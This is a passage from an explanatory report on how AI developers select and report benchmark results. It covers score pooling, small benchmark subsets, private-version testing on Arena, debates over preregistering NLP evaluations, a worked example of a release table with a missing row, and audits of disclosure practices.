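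Many of these models were variants of one basic design, so they were probably close in ability, and the common-gap model predicts the most reversals when models are close. There were six winners among the 55 models, so about fifty could not come first with any choice of four tasks.

Dehghani and colleagues pointed out that averaging also involves a judgment. It favors all-round models over one that excels at the single task a buyer needs. But they did not want to abolish common suites. In fields without one, such as recommender systems, they found that researchers had even more freedom to pick tests that suited their own methods.

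Lin and Lin cite Zhang and Hardt (2024), who continued this line of work, for the point that a suite's composition affects how sensitive its rankings are, with trade-offs that involve the suite's diversity. The example of models A and B suggests that this is because weights matter only when the tests disagree, but tests that always agree add little information. An evaluator that wants broad coverage therefore has to accept that its weights will decide some of the rankings.

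### Keeping every published score

An evaluator could also use every score it can find instead of choosing a suite. Lin and Lin tried this with their sparse collection of developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks.

A plain average would reward developers for reporting easy benchmarks. Lin and Lin instead fitted a curve to each benchmark that predicts the score of a model with ability θ:

f(θ) = Φ(a(θ − b))

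Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The number b is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model should score 50%, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. The procedure alternates six times between fitting the curves and using them to re-estimate each model's ability. A score of 60% on a hard benchmark can indicate more ability than 90% on an easy one. Lin and Lin also gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, so that ten near-identical coding tests would not count ten times.

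To test the method, they hid whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the models on the remaining scores, and compared that ranking with the rankings on the hidden benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.839 using the full pool and 0.804 using a suite of ten benchmarks from an old version of the Artificial Analysis list. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.018 to 0.052.

This does not show that pooling beats an outside evaluator, because the ten-benchmark suite also used developers' own scores, with all their differences in setup, rather than Artificial Analysis's measurements. In a broader comparison, Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with conflicting test conditions, and the full pool's advantage shrank to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant. Removing those benchmarks raised the small suite's correlation from 0.743 to 0.791. Adding all the other benchmarks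 instead raised it to 0.794. Consistent testing may therefore help about as much as a far larger pool, although the removal also changed which benchmarks were in the suite.

Pooling also can't recover results that nobody published. If a developer withholds every score that is lower than its model's general ability would predict, all the remaining scores lie above the curves, and the procedure overestimates the model's ability. The test on hidden benchmarks would not catch the error, because those rankings also consist of published scores. Lin and Lin studied this problem by deleting scores from BIG-bench, an older collection with almost no gaps. Predictions got worse when the deletions depended more strongly on the scores.

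### A small subset need not mislead

A small set of benchmarks can also rank models reliably. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) looks for small sets of datasets that rank models in the same order as a full collection. One of its methods describes each dataset by numerical features, then repeatedly adds the dataset that differs most from those already chosen. The method doesn't use the scores of the models being compared, so it can't favor any of them.

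Their best method needed only five of 112 datasets to rank 35 models, with a correlation of 0.95 to the full ranking. Those models classified time series, such as sensor readings, and were not language models. Careful selection also beat random choice on 57 language tasks for text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. It helped little or not at all for recommender systems.

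A ranking can be mostly right and still put the wrong model first. On the language tasks, the method that best preserved the overall order scored worse than random choice on how close to the top it placed the best model. This matters for announcements because they are mostly about first place.

For language model agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that subsets of medium-difficulty tasks usually kept the original ranking. Their lowest correlation with that ranking was 0.56, on SciCode, which has few such tasks. A random subset of SciCode could have a correlation as low as −0.19.

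### Developers can still choose which version to enter

An outside evaluator chooses the tests, but a developer may still choose which version of its model is ranked. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score that accounts for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers tested many private versions there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for vision. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none.

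Singh and colleagues then tried it themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops these models and competes on the leaderboard.)

In its reply, Arena said the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere that year. It estimated the advantage from testing 50 versions at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. The paper's simulations give much larger but inconsistent figures. One passage gives an advantage of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points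 from twenty. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary.

The disagreement is mostly about that variation. If all versions are equally good, the best of ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations above average by luck alone, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 50 about 2.25. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 such copies would gain about 20 points. Arena's figure of 11 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would need a standard deviation of about 65, which is too large to be explained by luck in the voting. Most of that gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. In that case the developer has found a better model,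 as Arena argued, or at least one that Arena's visitors like better.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena did not adopt either proposal. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several private versions and withdraw them. But if a developer releases a model after testing it privately, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models and no longer lets anyone stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

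New votes reduce the bias because the developer had not seen them when it picked the version. But if Arena pools them with the old votes, the bias shrinks only gradually. After 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the original advantage would remain. The developer is also still the only one who sees the scores of the versions it withdraws.

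## The choice is fixed before the results are known

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan of tests and analysis before the results are known. If a developer lists ten benchmarks in March and reports nine in April, anyone can see which one is missing. This works whether the developer or an outside evaluator runs the tests. Without such a list, readers have nothing to compare a release table with. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that companies highlight every benchmark they run internally.

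A developer that preregisters can still choose tests that suit its product. Preregistration only prevents it from choosing again after seeing the scores.

### The debate among language researchers

Preregistration comes largely from medicine, where the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to register every clinical study publicly before they recruit the first subject. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed it for natural-language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, and found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it.

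Van Miltenburg and colleagues propose that researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a website that records the date. The researchers then follow the plan as closely as they can, and if they depart from it, they explain in the final paper what changed and why. For an engineering experiment, they state on the form which dataset and metric they will use, with what settings, and how familiar they already are with the data. That familiarity matters because most test sets are public long before anyone registers a study. Van Miltenburg and colleagues still consider registration worthwhile, as long as the system's outputs and scores don't exist yet.

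Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, answered with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favors preregistration, and Socart, who opposes it. One of their examples closely resembles a cherry-picked release table. Bob believes a certain technique is the best, but it loses to another on three datasets, so he keeps looking until he finds three on which it wins. Ann gets the same disappointing results, publishes the finding that the other technique is better, and pretends she expected it. Socart argues that Ann's freedom to change her hypothesis afterward makes her less tempted to do what Bob did. Zeny replies that she could label her work exploratory, which seems right.

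Socart's better arguments are that researchers can explore in private and then register only the hypothesis that survived, and that they may fight harder to confirm a prediction once they have publicly committed to it. They may also prefer safe predictions, or register ideas early just to claim them. Zeny concedes that people can trick any system, but expects more openness on balance, and adds that early criticism of a plan can save an expensive experiment.

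Søgaard and colleagues recommend preregistration only where a false result would do real harm. They argue that most mistakes in NLP do little harm because other researchers can quickly repeat the work. They acknowledge that pretraining very large language models may be an exception, since few others can reproduce it.

The objection that a plan stifles curiosity carries less weight for release tables, because a company announcing a model already knows what it hopes to show. Private exploration is a more serious problem there, since a developer can test its model every day for months before anyone else sees it.

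### Proposals for testing models

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses 52 papers to list what a complete evaluation report should cover, and includes preregistration in that list. According to a funding pitch, *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, the *Evaluation Cards* database had no preregistration entry for any of 635 benchmarks. The pitch is for a tool to fill that gap. The database draws on published documents, so it could have missed a plan in a separate registry.

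No major developer is known to have preregistered the tests for a model release, but smaller projects have. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) froze its release candidate on October 2, 2026, before starting the final test. Its registered criteria included a comparison with Google's Gemma 4 31B on the same inputs. Outside testers can also preregister. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) locked the prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts before running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

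### What the plan has to fix

A bare list of benchmark names would leave a developer plenty of room to choose later.

| The plan fixes | What a developer could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks and their versions | Use last year's edition of a competition because the model did better on it |
| Subsets and excluded tasks | Exclude tasks after seeing which ones the model failed |
| Harness and compute budget | Rerun a disappointing test with better tools or more attempts |
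| Rival models and the source of their scores | Compare with an outdated version, or use the lowest published score |
| The main summary measure | Feature the average, the median or the number of wins, whichever looks best |
| The rule for a faulty test | Look for faults only in tests that the model lost |
| A promise to report every result | Drop a row |

Competitors' models are hard to choose in advance because a competitor may release a new one in the meantime. The plan can instead give a rule for choosing them, such as "the most expensive general-purpose model that each of these three companies sells on our release date". An outsider should be able to apply the rule and pick the same models.

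The rule for faulty tests needs the most care, as the retirement of SWE-bench Verified suggests. A sensible rule would specify who decides that a test is broken, which test replaces it, and that the old score stays in the table with a note. The plan can also include the wording for unfavorable results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, prepared fallback text for each way a claim could fail, then ran the final test once. Following that text, it reported one claim, about whether larger models describe themselves better, as "weakened".

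### A release with a missing row

Suppose a company, Alder, registers ten benchmarks for a new model on March 1. Its main measure is the model's average lead over one named rival. On April 20 it releases the model with nine scores and an average lead of 0.3 points. The missing benchmark tests how well models read long documents, and Alder says the grading software was faulty.

The registration lets readers work out how much the missing tenth result matters to the model's slight lead on the other nine. Those nine leads add up to 2.7 points, so the average over all ten is negative if Alder's model trails by more than 2.7 points on long documents. If results vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier examples, a randomly chosen test would be that bad about one time in six. The chance is higher if Alder tends to drop tests that go badly, so the claimed lead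 is doubtful.

If the average lead had been 1.2 points, the model would have to trail by more than 10.8 points on the missing test to fall behind overall. A deficit of 10.8 points is four standard deviations below the average lead, so the reader could mostly ignore the omission.

The reader still doesn't know whether the grading software was faulty. But an outside evaluator now knows which test to run, and anyone can check whether Alder followed its own rule for faulty tests.

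### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

The closest working example comes from research that uses language models as measuring instruments, for instance to label thousands of texts. A researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want, then report only that prompt. This is a form of p-hacking, trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Ordinary preregistration is a weak defense because the researcher can run the model privately before registering.

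*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible, then run the study on the first eligible model released afterward. Because that model isn't out when they register, they can't tune the prompt on it.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so labeling 3% or more as AI-written counted as a false finding. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. Models should pick the later day about half the time, so picking it 53% or more of the time also counted as a false finding. The team ran 14 existing models under 11 configurations,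 which varied the prompt, the randomness of the output and the number of items per request. They registered the protocol on March 25, 2026, and later ran it on six newer models.

Across all 20 models, configurations that gave a false finding on one model did not give it on the next in 17 of 23 cases on the review task (74%) and 32 of 44 on the diary task (73%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 54% to 88% for the review task and 58% to 84% for the diary task. Only the first new model, Grok 4.20, was a strict test of the registered protocol. Seven configurations had given false findings on the model before it, and six of those did not give them again on Grok.

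On the diary task, 24% of all usable published results crossed the 53% line. Configurations that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so picking a configuration because it had worked before gained the researcher almost nothing. Many of these false findings were probably due to chance, since a fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads 31% of the time. On the review task, 12% of all usable results crossed the line, compared with 26% for configurations that had crossed it on the previous model, so some of the bias did carry over.

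The method adds little delay, since the median wait for a new model was about ten days, and it detected real effects about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model did. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a prompt would not have been enough, because four of the six later models still gave a false finding under at least one configuration.

Registering tests for the next model before its release protects a researcher's findings because the researcher can't run the model yet. The model's developer can, and can also train it with the registered tests in mind, so the method doesn't protect developers' release tables. An outside evaluator could still use it by registering a suite for the next model released by any of several companies.

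### Objections and replies

A benchmark that separates models when the developer chooses it may be saturated by the time the new model is released. Reporting it anyway does little harm, because it will hardly affect the comparison. The developer can add newer tests under a separate heading, as researchers do with exploratory results.

Publishing the list also lets developers train for the tests on it. Popular benchmarks already have this problem, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI. Some registries let people keep a dated plan private until later. This could keep developers from training for the tests if an outside evaluator chose them, particularly if the questions are also private, but a developer that wrote its own plan already knows what is on it.

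The hardest objection to answer is that developers see scores throughout training, so it is unclear what "before the results" means. In a clinical trial the deadline for registering is obvious, but Søgaard and colleagues doubt that NLP has an equivalent. Suppose a developer runs 20 benchmarks on a half-trained version of its model and registers the five most favorable. If the benchmark-specific part of each gap has correlation r between the half-trained and finished versions, and the same spread t in both, the expected inflation is 1.21rt instead of 1.21t. With t = 3 and r = 0.8, that is 2.9 points instead of 3.6. Registering this late prevents the developer from dropping a benchmark afterward, but here it removes only a fifth of the bias from choosing favorable benchmarks.

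The developer could register its choice of benchmarks before training begins, or keep the previous release's list and only add to it. It could also disclose any test results it has already seen. *Calibrated Evidence Inference* reports that an earlier model had used the same test data, and that three of its design choices drew on those results. Readers can then allow for the bias, though disclosure doesn't remove it.

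Finally, nobody enforces the plan. Many medical journals refuse to publish trials that weren't registered in advance, but a company announces a model on its own website, where no editor can reject it. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, suggests that independent nonprofit auditors, funded by companies, governments and donors, handle all the benchmark scores in model releases. Even without auditors, anyone can spot a missing row, but cheating is harder to detect. Van Miltenburg and colleagues admit that nothing prevents a dishonest researcher from registering several plans, or a study that is already finished. Thomas and colleagues point out, however, that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another eventually makes every plan public.

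An honest plan can also change so often that it is hard to follow. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) published 147 dated amendments to their registered study and kept the predictions that failed. This openness is admirable, but few readers will work through 147 changes, even with one-line summaries.

### Disclosure as a weaker remedy

A developer could instead promise only to describe each published test properly. This would help with the conflicting scores that different setups produce. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* describes an audit that began after its researchers found two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon on the two reports and still couldn't tell which one to cite.

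The form has five fields: the exact benchmark and subset, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each field is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four that introduced older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models. The auditor found omissions but no false statements, which suggests that software that records these details automatically might fix much of the problem. One person did all the scoring, and the audit covered benchmark papers, not the results tables published with model releases.

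Reporting is also poor across larger samples. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a result, so readers usually had no second score for comparison. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

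Better forms would expose cherry-picking only if they had a field for listing every test the developer ran on the model. Even then, readers would have to trust the list, because no earlier list exists to check it against.

Official guidance has begun to touch on both remedies. According to the PRML pitch, a January 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, compares documenting criteria in advance with scientific preregistration. The comparison does not oblige anyone to publish every result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government evaluation bodies, says evaluators "should aim to provide enough information" for people to understand and trust the results. The same group's longer guide, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, not for companies writing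 their own announcements.
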